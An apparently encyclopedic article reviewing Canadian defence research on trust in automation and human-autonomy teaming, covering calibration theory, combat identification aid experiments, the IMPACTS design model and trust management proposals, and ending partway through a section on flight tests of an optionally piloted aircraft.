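# Trust in automation and human-machine teaming: the research of DRDC's Toronto Research Centre

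## The Toronto centre and what it means by trust

The Toronto Research Centre is a laboratory of Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the research agency of Canada's defence department. Its scientists study how people perform in military work. For more than twenty years they have studied trust in automation, including what leads soldiers, pilots and drone operators to believe a machine, when they act on its reports, and whether that belief is justified. A soldier may fire on friendly forces after believing a faulty aid, or lose the help of a good one by disbelieving it. The research has since widened to human-autonomy teaming, in which people and systems with some freedom of action work interdependently towards a shared goal.

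### From flight medicine to human-machine teams

The centre began with research on the physiology of aircrew. In the talk *Interaction-Centred Design for Optimizing Human-Autonomy Symbiosis Technology*, Ming Hou (2021), one of the centre's scientists, dates its founding to 1939, under Frederick Banting, the Nobel laureate known for discovering insulin. The defence department wanted to know how people withstand extremes of temperature and altitude. According to Downsview Park's *Defence and Civil Institute of Environmental Medicine*, the department partnered with academic laboratories, including the Banting and Best institute at the University of Toronto. This led to the No. 1 Clinical Investigation Unit, where civilian scientists worked alongside military staff, according to Canada's Aviation Hall of Fame. Wilbur Franks tested his anti-gravity suit, which helps pilots stay conscious in tight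 turns, in the group's first centrifuge.

Franks's laboratory became the air force's Institute of Aviation Medicine and later the Defence and Civil Institute of Environmental Medicine (DCIEM). Anyone looking for the early trust papers needs the name DCIEM, because a 2001 review of trust in teams has a DCIEM number. Its 2003 successors have DRDC numbers. In 2006 the name on the centre's home page was DRDC Toronto, and the present name came later.

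Today the centre is one of seven in the agency. DRDC's *Defence Research and Development Canada research centres* describes its field as "human-centric" science and technology and lists human-technology teaming among its specialties, along with training, health and information warfare. The centre shares a site with the Canadian Forces Environmental Medicine Establishment and still has the country's only centrifuge that can carry people. DRDC's *Research and development capabilities* describes three research teams. Trust research fits best in the one for "warfighter and system effectiveness", because that team supports the design, testing and purchase of technical systems.

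Little about the centre's standing had changed by late 2026. DRDC's *Work with the national leader in defence and security science and technology* (2026) still lists Toronto among the agency's seven centres, with a remit of human performance, training, medicine and human systems integration (fitting equipment and procedures to the people who use them). The wider agency has changed, and now houses the joint program office of BOREALIS, which the Government of Canada's *Bureau of Research, Engineering and Advanced Leadership in Innovation and Science* presents as a way to move new technology into military use faster. Neither document announces a reorganization of the Toronto centre. Trust research is also a small part of the agency's work. DRDC's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) covers micro-satellites, dried blood plasma and the choice of smoke grenades for Latvia, and has no entry on trust in automation.

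### Who does the work

Three staff scientists are central to this research. Justin Hollands, an engineering psychologist, worked with University of Toronto researchers on experiments in combat identification, the task of deciding whether a person or vehicle is friendly, neutral or hostile before engaging. Hou designs systems in which people and autonomous software share a task, including the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, a decision aid for drone crews. Geoffrey Ho wrote the 2021 paper on IMPACTS, the centre's trust model, with Hou and Dunwoody.

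Contractors did much of the centre's earlier thinking on trust. Humansystems Incorporated, a consultancy in Guelph, Ontario, wrote a series of trust reports for the centre. The title page of *Trust vs. Confidence* (Adams, 2005) lists Barbara Adams of Humansystems as author and project manager, gives a government contract number, and names a DRDC employee, Carol McCann, as "scientific authority". *Organizational Trust in the Canadian Forces* (Adams, Thomson and colleagues, 2008) followed the same arrangement with a different DRDC scientist, Megan Thompson. The contractor alone is responsible for the scientific validity of such reports, so they are not the centre's official position. Not every report got a careful final edit. The published version of the 2005 report still contains somebody's comment, "NOT SURE THAT I AGREE WITH THIS", at the end of a paragraph on how trust differs from confidence.

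Allied programmes mainly give the centre access to large exercises and foreign operators, which a laboratory in Toronto cannot provide. The centre took the Authority Pathway to Autonomous Warrior 2018, an exercise of The Technical Cooperation Program, through which Canada shares defence research with Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Hou also reports that NATO guidance on unmanned aircraft has adopted the centre's design approach.

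### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Researchers have used the word "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to take a risk, and for the risky act itself. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, separates these meanings using a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person faces risk. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving the system in charge.

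People's trust in automation can differ greatly from their reliance on it. A driver who thinks highly of a navigation app may leave it off on a short trip across town because typing in the address would take more time than the app could save. Another driver, convinced that the app picks bad roads, may still follow every turn it gives after arriving in a strange city at night with no map. Lee and See list several factors besides trust that affect reliance: a lack of time to switch the automation on, the effort of doing so, workload, the operator's confidence in their own skill, and their situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next). An experimenter who only counts how often people follow an aid therefore cannot tell how much they trust it.

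Neither term describes how good the machine is. Trustworthiness is how much trust a system deserves given its real capability and conduct, and trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See show this on a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

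They add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes with differences in capability. If the app is right 95% of the time downtown and 60% of the time on farm tracks, a driver who trusts it almost equally in both places has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver with high specificity might trust the app's route but doubt its arrival time, or stop trusting the position it shows when the car enters a tunnel.

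Perfectly calibrated trust in an aid does not determine whether someone should follow it. Suppose an aid is right seven times in ten and all errors are equally serious. Someone choosing between the aid's answer and their own should follow the aid if they are right six times in ten, but not if they are right eight times in ten, even though the correct level of trust in the aid is the same in both cases.

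Lee and See take the terms "misuse" and "disuse" from the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse is relying on automation more than is warranted, usually because the user has unknowingly violated an assumption on which it depends. Disuse is relying on it less than is warranted. As examples of misuse, they cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who left the autopilot in control as it flew the plane into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse, probably a more common kind of case, is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost the benefit. Both terms describe faulty behaviour, and overtrust need not be the cause, since an overloaded operator can misuse a system they don't trust. Lee and See concede that treating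 reliance as all or nothing is a simplification, because real automation has many modes and people often rely on it by degrees.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

The centre studied trust among soldiers before it studied trust in machines. Humansystems reviewed trust within teams in 2001, then built a model of how trust develops in small teams. In 2003 it also delivered the *Trust in Automated Systems Literature Review*, by Adams, Bruyn, Houde and Angelopoulos. Later authors cite that review for the point that trust has several dimensions. Adams cited it in 2005 to defend the more basic claim that "trust in automation" is a meaningful phrase.

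This work began because Joseph Baranski was running experiments on confidence at the centre, and nobody had settled whether he and the trust researchers were studying the same thing. Military usage added to the confusion. Adams notes that some people in uniform prefer the word "confidence" because "trust" sounds "touchy feely".

In Baranski's experiments a volunteer makes a simple judgement, such as whether two lines are parallel, and then rates it from 0 (certain of an error) to 100 (certain of being right), with 50 for a guess. Confidence here is the degree of belief in one specific hypothesis. It rests mostly on past frequencies, and the volunteer need have nothing at stake. For Adams, trust arises only where there is risk, vulnerability, uncertainty and dependence on another. It also involves explaining why the other party acted as they did, and so forming a view of what they are like.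 In her example, estimating from past meetings whether a colleague will turn up on time is a confidence judgement, while waiting for a friend on whom one's evening depends, and wondering whether this is the sort of person who is always late, is a matter of trust. She holds that no number of confidence judgements adds up to trust.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had argued that one may rely on a bridge or have confidence in it, but can trust only people, because only people have intentions. Adams rejects this, arguing that trust in a machine makes sense when it rests on "something more than simple probabilities and base rates". She does not say what the something more would be, and this is the weak point of the paper. Her definition of trust, taken from the work on small teams, refers to the competence, benevolence, integrity and predictability of another person. Competence and predictability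 apply easily to a rangefinder, but it is hard to see how benevolence could.

Lee and See have a better answer. They ground trust in a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). They keep intention but attribute it to the designers. Their definition is also narrower than Adams's, which includes a "willingness to act" on one's expectations. Lee and See would count that willingness as an intention, which comes after trust. "Trust" can therefore mean different things in the centre's early reports and in later work that follows Lee and See.

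Her distinction matters for laboratory research, though she does not discuss this. A volunteer who learns that an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, uses that number, and loses nothing by a mistake is showing something close to what Adams calls confidence. The result may not apply to a soldier whose mistake could kill a comrade.

### How much the machine does

Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. These functions closely match the four stages into which Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a surveillance drone, software might pick moving objects out of the video, label one of them a truck, recommend following it, and turn the aircraft. The level of automation at each stage can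 range from low to high. In choosing an action, a system at a low level might give the operator a list of options, one at a higher level might recommend a single option, and one at a still higher level might go ahead unless the operator objects.

The stage of automation affects trust, but not uniformly. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak (2017) compared young adults, military personnel and older adults, and varied the kind of technology, its reliability and its stage of automation. Trust depended on the combination of all these factors, so a finding about car drivers may not apply to infantry, or vice versa.

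Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, gathered published data on how imperfect automation affects human performance. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that as automation took on more of the task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people coped worse with failures and had poorer situation awareness. These problems were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. The usual explanation is that people who no longer make the decisions lose track of what those decisions depend on. Hou gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The aircraft's manoeuvring software acted on the controls by itself, and its designers had assumed that pilots could recognize a malfunction and override it within a few seconds.

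Hou calls that software an "AI-enabled system with autonomous functions". The description is generous, because the software was conventional flight-control code that pushed the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It also shows how loosely people in the field, including the centre's authors, can use "autonomy". The working distinction is that automation performs a set function in a set way, while an autonomous system has some latitude in how it pursues a goal as conditions change. Hou's own design framework describes a much more sophisticated system than Boeing's. It monitors the mission, the surroundings and the operator's behaviour and physiological signals, compares them with its models of the plan and of human cognition, and then changes its display or the amount of help it gives.

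Such a system is harder to trust correctly than an autopilot that holds an altitude, because its behaviour may change from day to day for reasons the operator cannot see. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, a Norwegian defence study, still treats an appropriate level of trust as the condition for successful teaming, and adds that the right level varies with the context. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, doubt that calibration, or matching trust to capability, is a sufficient goal. They argue that research on calibration has neglected the relationship between person and machine, in which each responds to the other over time. Their objection carries some weight because Lee did as much as anyone to make calibration the standard.

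## Do soldiers rely on an imperfect identification aid as they should?

It is easier to judge whether someone relies properly on a device with one function than on software that keeps adapting to its user. From 2006 to 2009, the Toronto centre's combat identification project studied a single-function aid meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. Greg Jamieson's group at the University of Toronto ran the trust experiments with Hollands. *Combat Identification (15au)*, the project manager's closeout report (Bryant, 2009), summarizes three of them.

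### The aid and its ambiguous answer

The aid consists of an interrogator on the rifle, which sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet, which decodes the query and replies. If a reply comes back, the target is a friend. Otherwise, the aid shows "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken or missing.

"Unknown" is therefore only a clue, and its value depends on what proportion of the targets that produce it are hostile. A soldier who treats every "unknown" as an enemy will eventually shoot a comrade whose battery is dead, but ignoring the reply entirely means losing some information.

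### Measuring reliance by willingness to fire

Jamieson's group found that earlier experiments had not clearly defined reliance. Counting how often people agree with an aid is a poor measure of it, because they may have reached the same answer by looking at the target. The group used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here the hit rate H is the proportion of enemies a participant fires at, and the false alarm rate F is the proportion of friends they fire at.

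Sensitivity, the ability to tell enemy from friend, is d' = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Response bias, or beta, measures how much evidence a person needs before firing. It is calculated at the point where they are just willing to fire, by dividing the likelihood of that evidence if the target is an enemy by its likelihood if the target is a friend. A low beta means the person is ready to shoot on weak evidence.

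*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement on aided detection, gives the optimal beta as (1 − p)/p if both kinds of error are equally bad, where p is the probability that the target is a real one. After an "unknown" reply, p is the share of unknown targets that are hostile. Comparing a person's actual beta with this optimum shows whether they rely on the reply too much or too little.

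Suppose a soldier who receives only "unknown" replies fires at 90% of enemies and 30% of friends. Then d' is 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81, and beta is about 0.50. If 80% of unknown targets are hostile, the optimal beta is 0.25, so the soldier is more hesitant to fire than the reply warrants and under-relies on it. If only 50% are hostile, the optimal beta is 1, so a soldier with the same firing rates fires too readily and over-relies on the reply.

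The assumption of equal payoffs matters a great deal. Among 100 unknown targets, 80 of them hostile, this soldier shoots 72 enemies and 6 friends. At the "optimal" beta of 0.25, the soldier would shoot about 76 enemies and 9 friends. That is fewer errors in total, but few commanders would call it an improvement. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as letting an enemy go, the optimal beta rises fourfold, from 0.25 to 1, and the same soldier is over-relying on the aid rather than under-relying on it. An experimenter can set the payoffs in a laboratory, but on operations they depend on law, orders and conscience, and can't be derived from a formula for reliance.

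Bias can also shift for reasons unrelated to the aid. Bryant reports another of the project's experiments, in which 28 Canadian Forces reservists patrolled a simulated village and were warned of a general threat before some blocks of trials. The warning made them more willing to report hostile contacts and slightly more likely to mistake a friend or civilian for an enemy. A soldier who has been warned of a threat may therefore look like one who relies too much on "unknown". Beta isolates reliance only when the experimenter holds such influences steady or compares the same person with and without the aid.

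Even perfect use of an aid brings a limited gain. If a person and an aid each have a d' of 1.5, and enemies and friends are equally common, each alone is right about 77% of the time. By the supplement's formulas, a person who shifts their line by the ideal amount after each of the aid's cues is right about 84% of the time. People probably shift it in the direction the aid indicates, but not far enough. Earlier research suggested this, and *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test it.

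### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published the first trust experiment in *Human Factors* in 2009. Twenty-four participants each did a simulated identification task with an aid set to more than one level of reliability. The experimenters told half of the participants what the level was.

According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves, but telling them the true figure led them to trust and rely on the aid appropriately. Bryant drew from this the design rule that an aid should display how reliable its outputs are.

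Hollands found something similar in later work on automatic target detection, in which software points out possible targets to a soldier. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, he said that participants who knew which way the software was biased "were more likely to identify targets in accordance with" that bias. They also detected targets much better with the software than without it, whatever its bias. Following a known bias makes sense only when the bias suits the situation. If software tends to label people as soldiers, and most of the people present are civilians, users should correct for that bias.

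It is less clear what the 2009 experiment shows about soldiers. In the summary, Bryant does not say who the 24 participants were or whether they had military training. The project had also planned a field evaluation of how people make identification decisions. Bryant looked at Bold Quest Plus, an exercise held at a Florida air base in July 2008, but it offered no direct way to measure human performance. The forward air controllers, who make many of the key identification decisions, produced no data because they were helping to run the exercise. Bryant complained that human factors had "frankly been an afterthought" in such exercises, and the project dropped the evaluation.

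Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested soldiers with real weapons, though on a smaller scale. Twelve American military police fired live rounds while wearing goggles of varying clarity, with an identification aid on the rifle that was either 100% or 60% reliable.

### Did trust carry the effect?

In the first experiment, participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Bryant takes this to suggest that belief shapes trust, which in turn shapes reliance.

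The correlations can't establish that. Suppose belief affects reliance only through trust, and that belief correlates with trust at 0.5 and trust with reliance at 0.5. Belief and reliance should then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. In a sample of 24, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant by the usual threshold, so an experiment of this size would probably not produce a significant result. The reported pattern is therefore compatible with Bryant's explanation.

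The links between belief and trust, and between trust and reliance, are equally compatible with belief having no effect on reliance. Belief and trust may go together because both are one person's opinions about the same aid. Trust and reliance may go together because people who notice themselves following the aid conclude that they must trust it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would at least need to check whether trust predicts reliance among people with the same belief. A better test would be to change trust directly and measure whether reliance changes too.

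The second experiment came close to doing this. Simulated aids in the laboratory differ from real prototypes in how the user activates them and in the form of their feedback, and the team tested whether these differences matter. They affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance. That counts against trust as the intermediary, although the change in trust may have been too small to have a visible effect. Bryant nevertheless concludes that the change in trust "may then influence their use of the system", even though the experiment mostly found no such effect.

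Disclosing the aid's reliability provides better evidence, since the experimenters controlled who received the figure. It shows that information about reliability can change reliance, but not that it does so through trust, because participants can apply the figure by simple arithmetic. Lee and See's theory, which underlies the project, gives trust a more limited role than Bryant does. In their account, trust guides reliance when complexity and unexpected situations make it impractical to understand the automation fully. A stated percentage removes some of that difficulty, so trust may have mattered least in the group that received it, which performed best.

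### Putting reliability on the display

A soldier on patrol needs to be able to read the reliability figure at a glance. The team proposed three designs: a graphic that breaks up and dims as reliability falls, a continuous proportion display, and a segmented proportion display. The third experiment compared the first two designs. It also tested whether to show reliability together with the identity feedback or separately. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson published this work in a journal in 2011.

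The degrading graphic improved participants' sensitivity, their ability to tell enemy from friend. The integrated format brought their reliance closer to the level the aid warranted. Bryant's summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of either effect, so it supports preferring integrated displays but doesn't show how much they would help.

Other evidence suggests that format may matter little. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied how an aid displayed its cues in a signal detection task, hoping to help people combine the aid's output with their own judgement. The format made no difference to how much people depended on the aid. This need not conflict with the Toronto result, because Bartlett and McCarley changed how the aid displayed its output, whereas the Toronto team changed how easily a person could connect that output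 with its reliability. Still, designers should not expect a better graphic alone to fix poor reliance.

### Stated trust and actual reliance in recent studies

Recent military research gives further reason to doubt that people's answers to questions about trust predict what they will do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 US Army aviators four simulated flying tasks to manage at once, with automation available for each. The aviators answered one questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation and another, after every trial, about their trust in this system. Scores on the first questionnaire predicted scores on the second, but neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation.

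The aviators also used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. They turned it on unprompted mainly for tracking and resource management, which need constant attention, and they were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a modest effect of trust, and trials of about five minutes gave the aviators little chance to notice a difference in reliability. But the effects of task and workload were strong enough to detect even in this sample.

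Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a larger experiment that comes closer to combat identification. They showed 236 West Point cadets pictures of aircraft to classify as friendly or hostile, then offered advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let the cadets change their answers. The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. Among 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the switching rates under the two descriptions were nearly identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

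Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibration among the cadets and credit military education as a likely cause. The result shows that future officers pay attention to information about testing. But the experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct, so although the cadets responded sensibly to the "extensively tested" label, the adviser that carried it was no more accurate than the other. The cadets also needed advice less, since they scored 77% in the practice round and the public scored 52%, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The two groups reported almost the same average trust in AI on the questionnaire (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets changed their answers only slightly more than half as often as the public.

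If stated trust is a poor guide to reliance, correcting people's trust may also be a poor way to improve their reliance. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this with people who accepted or rejected automated advice while managing uncrewed vehicles. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not improve the accuracy of their decisions about the advice. A more transparent display improved accuracy, made participants faster, and lowered their perceived workload. The feedback probably failed because it added no information about the advice, whereas the display gave participants something to check.

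### One reliability figure for changing conditions

The figure was accurate in the 2009 experiment because the experimenters had set it. No one can set it for a real patrol, because it depends on whom the soldier meets as well as on how reliable the device is. For example, if one transponder in ten fails, a soldier who aims at 50 enemies and 50 friends while assaulting a defended position will see "unknown" for all the enemies and 5 of the friends. Of those unknown targets, 91% are hostile. If the same soldier then patrols a village and aims at 10 enemies, 40 friends and 50 civilians, 64 targets will be unknown and only 16% of them will be hostile. If all wrongful shootings count equally, and are as bad as missing an enemy, the optimal beta rises from 0.1 to 5.4. A soldier who still relied on the 91% figure in the village would fire on evidence more than fifty times weaker than the situation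 there requires.

The soldier can see that the village is full of civilians, but an aid that recognizes people or vehicles by their appearance may lose accuracy with no outward sign, in fog or when the enemy changes uniform. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how well people notice such a loss. Sixty participants inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that began at 75% or 90% reliability. They then watched for a decline over 100 further trials, in which reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

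After 100 trials, the aid that started at 90% reliability had to lose about 4.6 points before half of the participants would have reported a decline, compared with about 2.5 points for the one that started at 75%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record makes people dismiss the first errors as chance. But the difference is partly due to bias, because people were quicker to suspect the weaker aid whether or not it had got worse. By the model's estimates, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the 75% aid when none had occurred, against 9% for the 90% aid. For someone told that an aid is 90% reliable, the practical danger is being slow to notice a decline. After only 40 trials, the model's estimate of the loss needed for half of the participants to report one is nearly 10 points, and few soldiers will get to make 40 identifications with immediate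 feedback before they have to make one that matters.

Giving users a single figure for an aid's reliability can correct a bad first guess, as it did in Toronto, as long as conditions resemble those in which the aid was tested. Otherwise, users need separate figures for conditions they can tell apart, or an aid that estimates its reliability case by case. Neyedli is now working towards case-by-case estimates. With Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, she has collected baseline data from 35 people on a simulated maritime threat assessment task, to prepare for adding Cognitive Shadow, an AI decision aid that models experts' strategies and estimates its own reliability. Such estimates can also be wrong, most likely in conditions that the aid's developers never tested.

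## Designing and managing trust in a human-autonomy team

The operator of a robot that plans its own route needs to know what the robot is doing and why, as well as how reliable it is. To meet this need, *IMPACT* (Hou, 2020) lists six properties that such a system should have: intention, measurability, predictability, agility, communication and transparency. *IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021) replaces predictability with performance and agility with adaptivity, and adds security. Predictability is now part of performance, so security is the main addition. *IMPACTS* includes it because an enemy can tamper with a networked system's sensors or training data.

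### From trust in people to trust in machines

Hou and colleagues base IMPACTS on the argument that as machines gain more freedom to decide, trust in them should closely resemble trust between people. People trust a leader who has both capability and integrity, so a machine needs both too. Hou and colleagues regard capability as largely settled, since some autonomous systems already outperform people in certain areas. The remaining problem is to give a machine something like human integrity, which they propose to solve with the seven IMPACTS properties.

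The comparison is the weakest step. It rests on Thomas Sheridan's prediction that trust in highly autonomous machines will come to look more like trust between people. Even if he is right, designers shouldn't necessarily encourage such trust, because people might wrongly trust a fluent machine as they would a colleague. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and others, which found that trust in robots depended most on how well the robot performed. That is closer to how people judge a tool than someone's character.

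Integrity is also hard to carry over from people to machines. A person shows it by keeping a promise they would gain from breaking, but a supply robot has nothing to gain by arriving late. Its operator needs to know whether it works and whether its designers built it for this sort of mission, which Lee and See's "performance" and "purpose" already cover. Hou's short 2024 paper, *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, takes its definition of integrity from the Canadian Armed Forces' statement of ethos. The definition requires strength of character and rules out conduct that is "in any way harmful". No system that helps a crew release a weapon could meet that standard if it were taken literally.

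### The seven properties

IMPACTS makes more sense as a list of design requirements than as a description of a machine's character. The right-hand column below applies each requirement to an imaginary robot that carries supplies to a patrol.

| Property | What the system must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Pursue the operator's goal within law and ethics, and make its own aim known | The display shows the robot heading for the patrol's new position |
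| Measurability | Let people observe its behaviour, measure its actions and analyse patterns | A log compares promised and actual arrival times |
| Performance | Behave consistently, do its intended job, make few errors and meet expectations | The robot arrives within five minutes of the promised time on nine trips in ten |
| Adaptivity | Detect changes in the person, the system or the surroundings, and adjust | The robot takes another route when a bridge is out |
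| Communication | Exchange information both ways, at the right time and in a usable form | The operator can get the robot's position without going through a menu |
| Transparency | Show its status and plans, its reasoning, and its predictions with their uncertainty | The display gives an arrival time, a margin of error and the reason for any delay |
| Security | Withstand accidents and attacks, and give users grounds for confidence in its protection | The robot detects and rejects a false position signal |

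These requirements can conflict. An adaptive system is harder to predict, and Hou and colleagues note that unexpected actions can quickly destroy trust. Their example of good adaptivity is a car that brakes without asking when its software detects that the driver is going too fast to stop. Elsewhere they cite the Boeing 737 Max as a failure of intention, because the pilots wanted one action while the software was attempting another. Both systems act without the operator's instruction, and the main difference is that the car's action is correct.

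### Building trust or calibrating it

A system with all seven properties must be reliable, because performance includes reliability. An unreliable system can still have most of the others, and some of these can raise trust by themselves. Hou and colleagues cite a study by Helldin in which people trusted a system more when it showed how accurate and uncertain its sensors were, although their workload rose and they took longer to make decisions. Hou and colleagues count the extra trust as a benefit, but it is a benefit only if the system was trustworthy.

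Suppose a clearer display adds 0.2 to everyone's trust on a scale from 0 to 1. If an operator's trust in a robot is 0.6 and should be 0.8, the display calibrates it correctly. If trust in another robot is already correct at 0.4, the same display raises it to 0.6, which is overtrust. To show that transparency improves calibration, an experimenter would need to find that it raises trust in systems people underrate and lowers it in systems they overrate.

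The 2021 paper doesn't make this distinction clearly, because it defines trustworthiness as "the perceived capability and/or integrity" of the machine. By that definition, a faulty robot is trustworthy if everyone believes it works. The paper mentions overtrust and calls for people and machines to calibrate their trust in each other, but it also tells engineers to "inspire confidence and build trust". For example, its security advice is to tell users how a system protects them rather than how it works inside, because too much detail may reduce trust. The paper also calls for the protection itself to be strong, but users who are given only this reassurance can't tell whether it is.

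In later work, Hou aims for an appropriate level of trust, one that fits the system's capability and the context, rather than building trust for its own sake. The 2024 paper calls this "trust-homeostasis", by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature within narrow limits. Hou and seven co-authors also described the approach in *ACM Computing Surveys*. The new aim is an improvement, but the 2024 paper announces seven properties and defines only six. It does not define measurability, the property on which the proposal depends most.

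### How the trust management system works

The proposed trust management system estimates how much an operator trusts a machine, compares that with how much trust the machine deserves, and acts when the two differ too much. Hou gives the example of a robot that loses its GPS signal, switches to a slower inertial method that works out its position from its own movements, and arrives late.

Before the mission, the system records the operator's general tendency to trust. During the mission, it adjusts this figure for the situation and for any difference between what the robot should have done and what it did, so the late arrival would lower the figure. The system also estimates how much trust the robot deserves. It starts with how trustworthy the operator finds the robot, using input from a module that monitors the operator's state, then corrects this with the robot's assessment of itself.

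A comparator checks one estimate against the other. If the result passes an upper or lower threshold, the comparator sends a request to an "adaptation engine", which infers why trust changed and selects a repair. In Hou's example, the robot apologizes for being late and explains that it lost GPS. It offers to warn the operator of future delays as early as possible and suggests manual control until the signal returns.

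Hou gives no formula in the paper, but an invented example shows how the comparison could go wrong. Suppose the system tolerates a difference of up to 0.2 between trust and trustworthiness, and an operator's trust is 0.9 in a robot that deserves only 0.5. The operator also perceives the robot's trustworthiness as 0.9, while the robot correctly rates itself at 0.5. If the system averages those two ratings, it estimates the robot's trustworthiness at 0.7. Because the operator's mistake raises this estimate as well as the operator's trust, the system measures a gap of 0.2 instead of the true 0.4 and does nothing.

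The late robot is an easy case because it detected the loss of its signal. A robot that assesses itself wrongly is more dangerous. Suppose an enemy transmits a false GPS signal. The receiver detects no fault, so the robot drives to the wrong hillside and still rates its own trustworthiness at 0.9. The operator sees where it has gone and lowers both their trust and their rating of its trustworthiness to 0.3. The system averages the two trustworthiness ratings to get 0.6, which is higher than the operator's trust, so it tries to raise that trust even though the operator was right to lower it.

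To avoid this, the system needs evidence independent of both the operator's opinion and the robot's self-assessment, such as a position report from another vehicle. The situation-assessment module in Hou's design might supply such evidence, but the paper does not describe using it to check the robot's rating. In *Interaction-Centred Design for Engineering A Resilient Human-AI Symbiotic Partnership*, Hou (2025) acknowledges that it is difficult to design "fully fail-proof" systems that use AI. A trust management system also uses AI, so its operator would have to decide how far to trust it.

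### Which repairs are acceptable

Hou rules out repairs that involve blame or denial as unethical. This is sensible for a robot trying to excuse itself, but a strict ban on blame could also stop it from reporting that the operator had entered the wrong destination. Permitted repairs can also do harm. An apology, for example, may raise trust without making the robot more likely to arrive on time in future. The early warning and the offer of manual control are more useful because they give the operator time to plan and a way to avoid the fault, although manual control requires someone who is already busy to drive the robot.

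Hou's thresholds cover both excessive and insufficient trust, but the only worked example is about regaining trust. When a robot with an excellent record is about to enter a forest where its sensors work badly, the useful message would be a warning to trust it less.

Trust repair also has limits. The World Economic Forum (2023) summarizes an experiment with 240 participants that tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises after a robot made mistakes. After three mistakes, none of these fully restored trust. The researchers worry that people who refuse to forgive robots may miss out on machines that could learn from their errors. But someone who trusts a robot less after three failures may be right to do so, and fully restoring that trust would then leave it poorly calibrated.

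*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes shifting from trust repair to "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand, because trust and the amount a task requires vary even when nothing has gone wrong. The proposed system would track indirect signs of trust during a mission and adjust the robot's behaviour in response. It would also vary the robot's autonomy so that people remain responsible for decisions that need value judgements. The proposal is still an outline, and one risk is that the level of trust needed to complete a task may be more than is warranted.

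### Trust aboard an optionally piloted aircraft

Hou's 2024 paper left building and testing a prototype to future work. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to field evidence. It reviews about 200 hours of data from flight tests between 2021 and 2023 of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. The aircraft was a two-seat Challenger 2 fitted with software from Ribbit, a Toronto company, that can taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground could take over.

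Two test pilots and three test engineers reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs of how closely the aircraft had followed its intended path. They then rated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (absolutely), and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control, which Wang and colleagues call the trust threshold. In their model, a person intervenes when the threshold rises above trust.

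During taxiing the threshold was very low, because the aircraft moved slowly and little could go wrong. The threshold rose during take-off as speed, vibration and workload increased, and gusty wind raised it further. When the nose dropped suddenly just after lift-off, pilots distrusted the software even if the movement was safe. The cockpit video shows a pilot's hand hovering over the switch that disengages the software. The threshold fell again once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or engine failure.

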